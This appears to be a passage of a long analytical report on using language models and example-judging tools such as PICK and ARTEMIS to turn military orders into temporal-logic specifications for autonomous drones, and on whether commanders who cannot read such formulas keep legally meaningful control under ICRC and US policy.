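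"Until" is another example. Schön and colleagues translate "stay out of parking lot 2 until you reach house 4" with strong until, which requires the robot to reach house 4. For a similar phrase in a traffic law, Saha and colleagues' system produced weak until, which doesn't require the second event to happen. A model that had learned to use strong until would translate "hold fire until authorised" into a formula that requires authorisation to be given eventually, and a benchmark with the same convention would mark it correct.

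### What a guaranteed success rate covers

Software by Sundarsingh and colleagues lets the user choose a success rate, say 95%, and requests help often enough to reach it, which is a stronger assurance than an average score. It uses conformal prediction, a method that calculates from a set of solved cases how much a model's answers must agree before the software accepts them.

At each step the software asks the model ten times for the next symbol of the formula and counts the answers. To calibrate, the researchers ran two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, on 200 orders with known formulas. For each order they recorded the lowest share of answers that the correct symbol received from either model at any step. They then calculated a threshold from these 200 shares. For a 95% target, the threshold is low enough that the correct symbol reaches it at every step in at least 191 of the 200 orders.

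Suppose the threshold is 30% and the order is "no release without authorisation", which can be correctly written as G(not(r and not a)). If six of the ten answers for the first symbol are "always" (G) and four are "not", both symbols clear the threshold, although a formula starting with "not" would restrict only the first step. The software then asks the second model and keeps only the symbols that clear the threshold for both models. If one symbol is left, the software uses it. If several are left, the user chooses one, or is supposed to stop the translation if the correct one isn't there.

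According to the theorem, the final formula has at least a 95% chance of being equivalent to the correct one if the order is drawn at random from the same source as the calibration orders. In tests with targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the success rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. Users had to help with at most 4% of the formulas, compared with 30% or more without the second model.

Each condition in the theorem is a problem for command:

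- **The user chooses correctly.** The proof assumes a user who picks the right symbol whenever the software offers it. In the example, this means knowing whether a half-written formula should continue with "always" or "not". Leaving out the "always" was the most common writing error in the 2022 study.
- **New orders resemble the calibration orders.** The researchers calibrated the software on delivery tasks and then tried it on communication, conversation and exploration tasks. With a 99% target, the success rate fell to 84.5%, but the software asked for help with only 6% of the formulas. It was usually wrong without showing any doubt. A new theatre or revised rules of engagement would be a change of this kind.
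- **The reference is what the speaker meant.** One test order told the robot to keep out of a certain region until it got to a certain street, "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. The robot may either make the delivery at any time or has to begin it once it has got to that street, depending on how one reads "while". The researchers chose the looser reading and counted the other as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if the person who supplied the calibration formulas reads orders differently from the person giving them.

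The 95% is also an average over many orders, so the failures could be concentrated among the rare orders that authorise force.

Wang and colleagues' software either accepts or withholds each formula. They guarantee a limit, set by the user, on the share of all orders for which it accepts a wrong formula, counting orders whose formulas it withholds. With a limit of 10%, the software accepted 35% of GPT-5.2's STL formulas. If it reached that limit, about 29% of the formulas it accepted would be wrong. An officer who heard "10% risk" would probably expect one accepted formula in ten to be wrong.

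### Rules as long as rules of engagement

None of these benchmarks contains military orders or rules of engagement. The closest material is the Virginia driving code, which Saha and colleagues used because lawyers and officials wrote it for human readers, with exceptions and cross-references. Its sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the instructions in an established robotics benchmark.

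In NeuroSTAR, two language models, each run at two settings, write four candidate formulas. Software finds traces on which the candidates disagree, and a language model judges which of those traces the text allows. The candidates are then rewritten until they converge. All four first attempts had the same meaning for 87% of the short robot instructions but only 25% of the driving laws. For the other 75% of the laws, at least one first attempt must have been wrong.

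After revision, the formulas for 107 of the 108 laws converged, and one of these was trivially true. The other 106 had no reference formulas, so the researchers took a shortest trace that each formula forbids and asked people whether the law forbids it too. They said it did in 89 cases (84%).

This is an encouraging result for long legal text, but the test mainly catches formulas that are too strict. Suppose the rule is "no release without authorisation" and the system writes "r implies a", without the "always". A shortest trace that this formula forbids is a single step with an unauthorised release. Reviewers would agree that the rule forbids it too, so the formula would pass, even though it allows unauthorised releases at every later step. To find that error, reviewers would have to check traces the formula accepts, which Saha and colleagues suggest for future evaluations.

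Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 352 propositions for the driving code, such as whether the vehicle is off the road. A model could write a similar list for rules of engagement, but "hostile intent" would remain as vague as it is in the prose rules.

### When the reviewer can't read the formula

In most of these designs, a person approves the result. If that person can't read the formula, the model has only moved the difficulty from writing to checking, and Siu and colleagues found that people tended to approve bad specifications when checking them. The usual remedy is an explanation in English. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), for instance, the language model explains each formula it writes.

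A model's explanation can be wrong because it describes the order instead of the formula. Asked to explain "r implies a", a model that has just read the order might write "a weapon may be released only with authorisation". The commander would agree, but the formula requires this only at the first step. Bayat and colleagues reduce this risk by using fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and basing the user's approval on that text alone. However, the rules translate the formula's "until" as the English "until", so a commander who ordered "hold fire until authorised" would see much the same sentence again and would not learn that the formula requires authorisation to be given eventually.

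Wang and colleagues tested how well such restatements expose errors, though with a model as the reader. GPT-5.2 restated each formula in English, and GPT-5.4 compared the restatement with the original instruction. Given one right and one wrong STL formula, this method rated the wrong one as more suspect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 87% for a logic about the positions of objects. Part of the weak STL result must come from faulty references, but it still suggests that reading a restatement is a poor way to find errors, even for a careful reader.

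Few studies have tested this with people. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) gave students model-written explanations of LTL formulas, which is closer to the commander's situation. But helping a student understand a given formula is easier than helping an officer notice that a formula doesn't match the order.

### A translator that asks questions

The best reply to all this is that a good translator would ask about an ambiguous order instead of guessing. The order about the link and the camera has two readings, so the translator would ask, "If the camera has failed but the link works, may the drone fire?" An officer can answer that without knowing any logic. A model that writes formulas reliably and asks about ambiguities might then do better than novices and experts, since both make mistakes of logic and neither can tell from an ambiguous order alone what the commander meant.

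Some evidence suggests that models translate requirements more accurately with help from a user who knows what is intended. On 36 hard requirements, nl2spec with the early model Codex got 58% right when it had examples to follow, and 86% when a user could correct its intermediate steps. With GPT-3.5 the gain was smaller, from 47% to 58%. Sundarsingh and colleagues' method was right 87% of the time when it used only GPT-4o's most frequent answers, and up to 99% with a second model and occasional help from a user. Telling a model to revise its own work is less reliable. In Danso and colleagues' test on 56 security requirements, Claude 4.5 improved from 53% to 59% after revising when it had a list of propositions, but fell from 47% to 40% when it had to find them itself.

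In the two successful systems, though, users corrected pieces of formula or chose symbols. The gains therefore show how much a system improves with help that most officers can't give. NeuroSTAR finds traces on which the candidate formulas disagree and asks a language model about them, but a commander could answer those questions instead. The first candidates would disagree about 13% of the time for short instructions and 75% of the time for rules as long as the driving laws, where the commander might face several questions about each rule. None of these papers compares such a system with novices and experts on the same orders.

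The approach also requires the model to detect when it should ask for clarification. In Wang and colleagues' STL test, when GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all five attempts, 37.5% of the formulas were still wrong. If every attempt uses the loose reading of the link-and-camera order, there is no disagreement to prompt a question. A developer could instruct the model to look for other readings, and current models may well do this better than GPT-5.2, but these experiments didn't test that.

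Clarifying questions also require someone who can answer them. Schön and colleagues designed their translator to work without a network connection and without asking the user for clarification, because a robot may have to interpret new instructions on the spot. If a drone receives an ambiguous order just before its link fails, it has to choose a reading or refuse the order. Refusing is safer, but it can leave the commander without a formula. With a risk limit of 10%, Wang and colleagues' software withheld every formula that GPT-5.2 wrote in LTL.

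## Whether people can check a specification by judging examples of behaviour

A commander who can't read a formula may still be able to say whether a drone should have fired in a particular situation. Several research groups have built tools in which the user judges short sequences of events and software discards the candidate formulas that conflict with the user's answers. The most useful examples are distinguishing traces, which at least one candidate allows and another forbids.

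In two other formal languages, people who judged examples found the right expression more often than people who chose from a list. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the only published test with people gave a success rate of 56%.

### How PICK narrows the candidates

In PICK, a tool by Prasad and colleagues, a language model turns an English description into several candidate formulas, and about four seems to be a good number. The tool can add variants based on known misconceptions, such as a version without the "always". It then merges equivalent candidates and looks for traces on which the rest disagree. It can do this exactly for LTL, because if A and B are candidates, "A and not B" is also an LTL formula, and existing programs can produce a trace that satisfies it.

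The user sees two traces side by side and accepts or rejects each one. "Unsure" is also an option and has no effect on the scores. The other answers count as votes on every candidate:

- If the user accepts a trace, each candidate that allows it gets an upvote and each candidate that forbids it gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a trace, each candidate that allows it gets a downvote. Candidates that forbid it get nothing.

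Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The last candidate left needs at least one upvote, so a formula can't win merely because the user disliked all the others. If no candidate remains, PICK reports that none fits. The user can then reword the description, and PICK applies all the earlier judgements to the new candidates. Users can also change an earlier answer, which may restore an eliminated candidate.

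Prasad and colleagues settled on two downvotes after pilot studies in which a single downvote left many people with no candidates at all.

### PICK on the hold-fire order

In the three formulas for "hold fire until authorised", r is a weapon release and a is authorisation in force. If the officer means that every release needs authorisation at that moment, the correct formula is G(r implies a). PICK might show these four traces, two at a time. The scores are running totals.

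| Trace | Officer | (not r) U a | (not r) W a | G(r implies a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing ever happens | Accepts | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| a at step 1 only, r at step 3 | Rejects | 0 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| a and r together at step 2 | Accepts | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 1 down | 2 up, 0 down |
| a at step 1 only, r at step 2 | Rejects | 1 up, 3 down (out) | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 0 down |

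After four answers only G(r implies a) is left, and the officer has never had to know what "until" means in LTL.

The procedure can also reach the right formula despite a mistake. Suppose the officer rejects the uneventful flight because they consider a mission in which nothing happens a failure. Weak until and G(r implies a) each get a downvote. The officer then rejects both examples in which a release follows the lapse of authority. This eliminates both until formulas, and the procedure selects G(r implies a), which has an upvote from the authorised release.

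An officer who means weak until has no such margin. If a and r are the only propositions, strong and weak until disagree on only one trace, the one in which neither proposition ever becomes true. A threshold of two downvotes could never be met, so PICK lowers it to the number of distinguishing traces, here one. A single careless click then determines whether the chosen specification counts the mission as failed when authorisation never comes.

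### What happened when people used it

The LTL study recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They needed programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic, but didn't need to know LTL. After a tutorial and three or four practice judgements, they worked through three sentences about coloured lights from Greenman and colleagues' studies. They never saw a formula. People trained in LTL had written the candidate formulas in those earlier studies, so the experiment didn't involve a language model. The candidates always included a correct formula.

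| Sentence | Candidates | Median judgements, all participants | Median judgements, those who ended with the correct formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for good | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 13 | 14 |

The number of judgements rose slowly with the number of candidates. Three candidates took eight judgements, partly because a formula needed four upvotes to win in this study.

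Participants ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56%). People trained in LTL who wrote formulas for the same sentences got 43% right in the 2022 study and 44% in the 2024 study. Choosing a formula is easier than writing one, though, because picking a candidate at random would have been right about 20% of the time.

The overall advantage also comes from one sentence, "red is on in exactly one state". In the data that Prasad and colleagues released with their paper, the novices' odds of success on it were about six times those of the trained people. This is the sentence where even specialists forgot to restrict what came before, so the method helped most with one of the most dangerous known mistakes. On "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", the novices did somewhat worse than the trained people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

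One possible reason is that the correct formula for that sentence, G(red implies F blue), is the strictest of its three candidates. Someone who judges correctly can eliminate the other two only by rejecting traces that those formulas wrongly allow, and people in the 2022 study were worse at recognising violations. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, it matters for weapons, where the correct formula will often be the strictest candidate.

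No group in the LTL study chose from a list of formulas, so the study doesn't show that examples work better than formulas in LTL. Prasad and colleagues made that comparison for regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and for access-control policies, which state who may read or change which files. Each group had 50 people. The table averages the published scores.

| Task | Chose from a list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
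| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular expressions (4 problems) | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Access-control policies (3 problems) | 44% | 65% | 67% |

On five of the seven problems, at least one of the groups that judged examples did significantly better than the group that chose from a list. For people who judged examples, also seeing the list made no significant difference. Even among the 13 people in the list-only group who used regular expressions regularly, none solved both of the problems on which that group did worst.

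One of those problems had no correct candidate. Only 26% of the people with a list noticed, compared with 70% and 66% in the two groups that judged examples. This is the best evidence that the method can expose a bad set of candidates, but the results probably overstate PICK's benefit, because anyone who eliminated every candidate by mistake also counted as right.

For a weapon, the way people fail matters. In the access-control study, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to end with no policy, whereas people with a list tended to end with a policy that was slightly wrong. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test whether the difference was significant. If commanders failed in the same way, many of their failures would leave them without a formula, which is much safer than having one that permits too much. The 56% figure for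 LTL doesn't distinguish between ending with no formula and ending with a wrong one.

### Hundreds of candidates

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool from Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center designed to keep the number of questions low when a language model has produced hundreds of candidates. The model breaks a requirement into pieces and writes several versions of each in FRETISH or a similar restricted English, which software then turns into LTL formulas.

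One example is an autopilot requirement from Lockheed Martin. When the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits, in certain circumstances, the system must "latch an autopilot pullup". The user first confirms that the pieces of the requirement preserve everything in the original sentence, then judges short traces for each piece. For "exceeding sensor limits", the traces distinguish the FRETISH "upon" from "whenever". For the pullup, the traces show only whether the aircraft is pulling up at each step, so the user can ignore the rest of the requirement. To allow this, the software works out a small formula for each piece that has the same effect as the piece in every full formula that could contain it.

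The software also looks for the trace that divides the remaining candidates most evenly, so either answer removes about half of them. The pullup had nine possible versions, and three answers were enough to choose one.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from fields such as aviation, medical ventilators and nuclear robotics. The longest series of questions had 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates in pairs. On average, ARTEMIS used 1.74 times fewer traces. The traces averaged about three steps. Generating them took 19 seconds on average, but about 40 minutes in the slowest case.

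These results cover only the number of questions, because no person answered them. The researchers simulated a user who always answered in line with an expert's formula, and they added the experts' formulas to the candidates. Without that addition, 31 of the 218 requirements (14%) would have had no acceptable candidate, even after Gemini 2.5 Flash had written 1,000. Current models would probably do better, but better models won't remove the ambiguity in the requirements. For one ventilator requirement, the experts accepted 64 different specifications as plausible.

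Halving the candidates with each answer leaves no room for error. On the hold-fire order, two traces would do the work of PICK's four:

| Nothing ever happens | Release after authority lapses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Reject | G(r implies a) |
| Accept | Accept | (not r) W a |
| Reject | Accept | (not r) U a |
| Reject | Reject | None fits |

An officer who means G(r implies a) but accepts the lapsed release by mistake gets the weak-until formula, the loosest of the three. With PICK, the same officer would still reach the right formula by rejecting the next two lapsed releases. The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of questions. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 11 answers are right only 57% of the time. A tool for commanders should probably ask more questions than the minimum and use the extra ones to catch mistakes.

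### Checks that need no reader

Software can also check a formula without human help. A contradiction check tests whether any trace satisfies the specification, and a realizability check tests whether any controller could guarantee it. A triviality check finds formulas that hold whatever happens, and can also flag a plan that satisfies a rule only because the rule never applied, as when a drone that never fires satisfies G(r implies a).

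Suppose a person controls authorisation and the drone controls releases. Six formulas then give these results:

| Formula | Contradictory? | Can a controller guarantee it? | True of every trace? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G(not r) and F r | Yes | No | No |
| (not r) U a | No | No | No |
| (not r) W r | No | Yes | Yes |
| r implies a | No | Yes | No |
| (not r) W a | No | Yes | No |
| G(r implies a) | No | Yes | No |

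The checks expose three of these. The conjunction of G(not r) and F r both forbids and requires a release. The formula with strong until requires an authorisation, which may never come. The formula (not r) W r, which an author could produce by typing r instead of a, is true of every trace because no release can come before the first release.

The other three formulas get identical results, although only G(r implies a) forbids every unauthorised release. All three checks miss a formula that forbids some behaviour but not enough. They take little effort, and a staff should run them before consulting a commander, but passing them is very weak evidence that the drone won't fire without authority.

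In simulation, a person also watches what happens. Mendoza and colleagues point out that a simulator such as FRET's produces traces for one formula but doesn't directly distinguish it from the alternatives. The user also has to think of the situation to simulate.

Random simulation removes that burden, but it can easily miss rare cases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* used random runs to test the results of one version of its learning software, which took a shortcut and sometimes stopped with a wrong formula. When any sequence of events was possible, 60 runs exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In simulated worlds with maps and rules of movement, which are closer to a drone mission, 60 runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21.

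The formulas that escaped detection gave the wrong verdict on at most 0.2% of runs. At a rate of 0.2%, it takes about 1,500 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one error. If P random runs reveal no error, the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. For 60 clean runs and 95% confidence, that limit is 5%. It counts all errors equally, so it doesn't distinguish late deliveries from unauthorised attacks among any errors that remain.

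The same software found the right formula in all 180 runs when it compared its current formula with every remaining candidate and searched for a trace that satisfied one but not the other. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, and the right formula was always among those the software could search.

### What the examples can leave out

Suppose an officer wants each authorisation to cover one release. None of the three hold-fire formulas limits the number of releases, and none of the four traces in the PICK run contains more than one. PICK would return G(r implies a) after four sensible answers, and that formula would let the drone drop six bombs while a single authorisation was in force. Prasad and colleagues suggest that in critical settings a user could keep judging traces that the last remaining candidate allows or forbids. That would help if one of those traces contained two releases.

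The learning software in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* deals with missing candidates by keeping every formula that fits the answers so far, up to a size limit. It generated up to 5.1 million formulas and still needed only about 16 judgements on average when any sequence of events was possible. But the number of formulas grows very fast with the size limit, which counts operators and propositions. One run with a limit of nine generated 31 million formulas and needed 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The rule that forbids releases between a withdrawal of authority and the next grant, G((w and not g) implies ((not r) W g)), has size 11 when written with the software's operators, and it might be only one of many rules in an order.

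Traces can also omit a relevant fact. If the candidate specifications mention only releases and authorisation, the examples will show only those. An officer who sees authorisation at step 1 and a release at step 3 can't tell whether headquarters withdrew its permission or sent a message that lasted one step. The right answer depends on which happened, so the officer may have to answer "unsure".

Some tools show only traces that are possible in a model of the world, so the user doesn't have to judge absurd examples. But a mistake in the model can exclude traces the user needs to see. If the modeller wrongly assumed that authorisation never lapses once given, weak until and G(r implies a) agree on every trace the model allows. The software then treats them as equivalent and never shows the officer a trace in which authorisation lapses.

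A more awkward problem is that the officer's intention may match none of the candidates exactly. In the earlier grid example, the specification kept the robot in the bottom two rows only until step 6, and extending that limit to step 12 closed the gap. Only the original formula allows plans in which the robot climbs above those rows between steps 7 and 12. The hostile robot tags it if it climbs at x = 4, but it reaches the flag safely if it climbs at x = 6 and comes back down.

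A user who sees two of the safe detours will reasonably accept both. Those answers eliminate the stricter formula and leave the one with the loophole. If the losing plans come up first, the same user's answers eliminate the one with the loophole instead. Two answers of each kind would eliminate both formulas, which would at least be a warning. The result therefore depends on which distinguishing traces the software chooses, and PICK doesn't choose them by how much harm they would do. PICK can include examples that a language model suggests, and a developer could ask the model for dangerous ones, but nobody has tested whether this would be enough.

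Trace length is a separate difficulty. Traces of two or three states were enough to distinguish many of the candidates in the PICK study, but specifications with time limits require longer ones. If one step lasts a second, a trace that separates "within 10 minutes" from "within 11 minutes" has more than 600 steps. A display could compress the uneventful parts, but a trace would be harder to simplify if an officer needed a map, a target list and the rules of engagement to judge it. Prasad and colleagues decided against applying PICK to database queries partly because users would have to check each result against the underlying tables.

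Finally, people misjudge examples even when the correct formula is available. It was always available in the LTL study, so all 66 failures came from participants' judgements or from their reading of the sentences. Commanders might do better because they would be judging their own intentions rather than someone else's sentence about lights. Judging examples might also help them notice before a launch that they hadn't decided what they wanted.

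### Comparing chosen examples with self-made ones

When Hurley and colleagues had people draw their own plans before judging a specification, accuracy barely improved. Examples chosen by software may help more, because people who drew plans had to understand the formula well enough to obey it, and many didn't. Even in the group that received feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 plans for violating the specification. With PICK, the software works out which formulas allow a trace, and the user only has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

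People who believe a specification is sound also tend to draw plans that confirm it. Software instead picks a trace that satisfies one formula but not another, whatever the user believes. Prasad and colleagues add that recognising a good or bad case is generally easier than inventing one, and that seeing two similar cases side by side helps people notice differences. These psychological arguments are plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks, so their scores can't show whether the arguments are right.

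A direct comparison could use Hurley and colleagues' game, with the same specifications, number of plans and time limit for four groups:

- One group draws its own plans.
- Another judges plans that someone in the drawing group drew.
- Another judges random plans that satisfy the specification.
- The last judges plans on which candidate formulas disagree.

Each participant would then approve or reject the specification, and anyone who rejected it would point to a plan that satisfies it but loses. If people who judged a stranger's plans did as well as those given distinguishing traces, the benefit would come from judging plans rather than drawing them, and a colleague could supply the examples. If random plans worked as well, there would be no need to generate rival formulas.

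A person or language model with no information about the planted loopholes would have to write the rival formulas. Otherwise the software would reveal the answer to participants. Some sets should contain no correct formula, and some should contain a formula whose loophole appears in only a few of the distinguishing plans. The main result would be the number of dangerous specifications each group approved. The study would separately count wrongly rejected specifications and cases that ended without a formula.

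## Whether responsible control requires understanding the specification

The experiments suggest that many people who approve a formula don't know what it permits. Whether a commander in that position has lost control of a weapon is a further question, partly about law and morality. The argument for "yes" runs as follows:

1. A commander controls force through a specification only if the commander can foresee what it permits.
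2. A commander who misunderstands a specification can't foresee what it permits.
3. Such misunderstanding is common.
4. So control over force can't rest on the specification alone.

The premises show only that commanders who rely on specifications will often lack control. The conclusion also requires the premise that a method that often fails, and does so without warning, isn't good enough for lethal force. Most people would agree, but someone who thought every alternative was worse might not. The argument is also only about relying on specifications alone, so it doesn't count against a formula backed by tests, supervision and independent checks.

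### What a commander has to foresee

Nobody can foresee every course of events that a formula permits, and commanders can't foresee every effect of other weapons either. An artillery officer doesn't know where each fragment will land, but should know how far fragments can fly and who is within that distance. The claim about foresight is plausible only if it means knowing limits of this kind. A commander who approves G(r implies a), where r means "a weapon is released" and a means "authorisation is in force", should know that the drone can't fire without authorisation, but needn't know its route.

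The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation unconnected with ICRAC, asks for something close to this. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concerns weapons that, once activated, select and strike targets without human intervention. Their users don't choose the particular target, place or moment. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess "the lawfulness of all possible strikes" before activation. The assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

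This assessment has the same logical form as the capture-the-flag task, which participants got wrong more often than right when a losing plan existed. The ICRC thinks the assessment is possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes low. Nobody has measured how low that number must be for an officer to make the assessment reliably.

Whether the duty applies can depend on what the proposition *a* means, even when the formula, G(*r* implies *a*), stays the same. If a person sets *a* to true for one identified target at a time, that person has chosen the target, and the drone probably falls outside the ICRC's definition. If *a* is a standing authorisation that covers a zone for six hours, the drone selects the targets and the duty applies in full.

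The ICRC also holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. If the ICRC is right, the officer who activates a drone under a specification makes the legal judgement for every strike that follows, possibly hours ahead and without knowing the target.

### What current rules require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is less demanding. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each system must undergo rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, and the military must establish training, doctrine and procedures for it. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. People who authorise or operate such weapons must act "with appropriate care", in the words of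 a department summary, and follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

The word "appropriate" does not specify how well a commander must understand a mission rule. The directive's validation also applies to the weapon system, whereas someone must validate each new mission formula.

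The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. That deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December.

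Congress may put the existing phrase into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would look like. Other phrases in use include "meaningful human control" and "effective human control", both mentioned in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

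International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) came closer to requiring foresight before they stalled. In 2023, the CCW's expert group agreed that control over autonomous weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", as quoted by ICRC. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the group's draft report of July 2026, which prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and included specific measures for human judgement and control.

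The group adopted a heavily watered-down report in September, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to binding rules. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and at their review conference in November they failed to agree on treaty negotiations. They instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped from the text. ICRC (2026) publicly regretted the outcome.

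No new treaty will therefore soon settle how much a commander must foresee, but older duties remain in force. The duty of precaution bears most directly on specifications. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. The ICRC reads this duty to mean that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", and a mission specification is such an instruction. If the ICRC is right, the argument's conclusion holds even for commanders who read formulas perfectly.

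### Weapons whose software commanders can't read

Commanders already rely on software they can't read. Some defensive guns detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the officers in charge depend on tests, legal reviews and training. If they have control over those guns, it isn't obvious why an officer who can't read temporal logic would lack control over a drone.

An example from the ICRC supports part of this objection. To judge whether an attack with a guided bomb is lawful, a commander needs to know whether the bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because an enemy can feed false signals to a GPS receiver and block a laser with smoke. The commander needs to understand how the weapon behaves and what can make it go wrong, but not the guidance equations.

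But the test record of such a weapon covers behaviour that does not change. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time. If a gun that always follows the same rule completes 1,000 realistic trials without a failure, its users can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, as long as the trials resemble actual use. A new mission rule has no such record, and tests of the planner show only that it follows the formulas it is given, whether or not they are correct.

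Software can simulate a new formula thousands of times before launch, which narrows the difference between it and a missile-defence gun. But somebody still has to recognise a bad outcome among the simulated runs or state it formally, and that takes much of the understanding that the simulation was supposed to replace. This problem does not arise with the gun, because everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a failure.

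It's also unclear whether a new mission formula requires a new legal review of the weapon. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must review new weapons, and the ICRC says they must repeat the review after any modification that alters how a weapon functions. If every new formula counts as such a modification, lawyers would have to review the weapon before each mission, but if none does, no weapons review would cover the text that determines when the drone may fire.

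Standing rules offer a partial solution. Let S be a restriction that specialists have reviewed and tested, such as G(r implies a), and let M be the formula for the current mission. If the planner has to satisfy "S and M", every trace it can choose satisfies S, whatever M contains. The evidence from reviewing and testing S therefore still applies to later missions, provided the propositions keep their meaning and the software never relaxes S when it can't find a plan. A mistake in M can still make the mission impossible or permit something that S doesn't cover.

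This protection depends on joining the rules with "and". Some synthesis tools also let authors state assumptions about the environment, which gives the specification the form "assumptions imply requirements". If k means that the link is working, and the author adds the assumption that it always works, the specification becomes "G k implies G(r implies a)". If the link drops at step 10, G k is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the drone does next. From then on, the drone can fire without authorisation and still satisfy the specification, when no one can recall it. The author may have seen the assumption as a harmless fact about the radio, so a force that relies on standing rules has to keep mission authors from attaching assumptions to them.

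### Knowing the notation and knowing the behaviour

An officer can misunderstand a formula and still know what the drone will do. An officer who cannot read (not r) W a, but remembers from a rehearsal that the drone kept firing after authorisation lapsed, can foresee the dangerous release better than a colleague who can recite the definition of weak until but never thinks of a lapse. Some participants in the drawing experiment were like the colleague, in that they drew plans that satisfied a specification but overlooked the plans that lost.

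The ICRC's account of what users must understand covers how the sensors work, how the target profile is defined, the likely effects in the circumstances, and the risks of error, tampering and enemy deception. It doesn't mention notation, and an officer could learn much of what it lists from trials, briefings and well-chosen examples. But examples cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and an officer who misunderstands the rule will extrapolate wrongly from them.

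The premise about misunderstanding therefore needs rewording. An officer can't foresee an outcome without knowing, from reading the specification or in some other way, that the specification permits it. The reworded premise is hard to dispute, but it no longer implies that commanders must learn temporal logic.

A successful mission doesn't prove that the commander had control. Suppose an officer approves a specification that uses weak until, believing that it forbids fire after authorisation lapses, and authorisation never lapses. The drone behaves as the officer expected, but it could have fired if headquarters had withdrawn permission. Control depends partly on what would have happened in situations that didn't arise, so a clean record over a few missions is weak evidence of it.

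The claim that misunderstanding is common rests on error rates among students and researchers, so applying it to officers is an inference. For control, the relevant number is how many overly permissive formulas would get past specialists, software checks and rehearsals and end up on an armed drone, and no one has measured it. The argument works nearly as well with the more cautious premise that nobody can yet show such errors to be rare. This premise puts the burden of proof on the armed force that wants to use specifications, as the ICRC would. The ICRC describes using a weapon whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain as "tantamount to blind firing".

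### What a correct formula leaves open

A drone can't directly observe whether a target is hostile. If h means "the target is hostile" and c means "a classifier reports a hostile target", a drone given the rule G(r implies h) actually enforces G(r implies c).

The difference can be large even if the classifier is good. If an area contains 5 enemy military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, a classifier that detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones will flag, on average, 4.75 military vehicles and 4.95 civilian ones. More than half of the vehicles the drone may attack are then civilian, and the monitor raises no alarm because attacking them satisfies the formula.

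Some legal categories have no fixed appearance, so a better classifier would help only partly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them stays protected from attack, while one who takes them to help the enemy loses protection for as long as the act lasts. The two may look identical on camera. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, and others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC concludes that such categories "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

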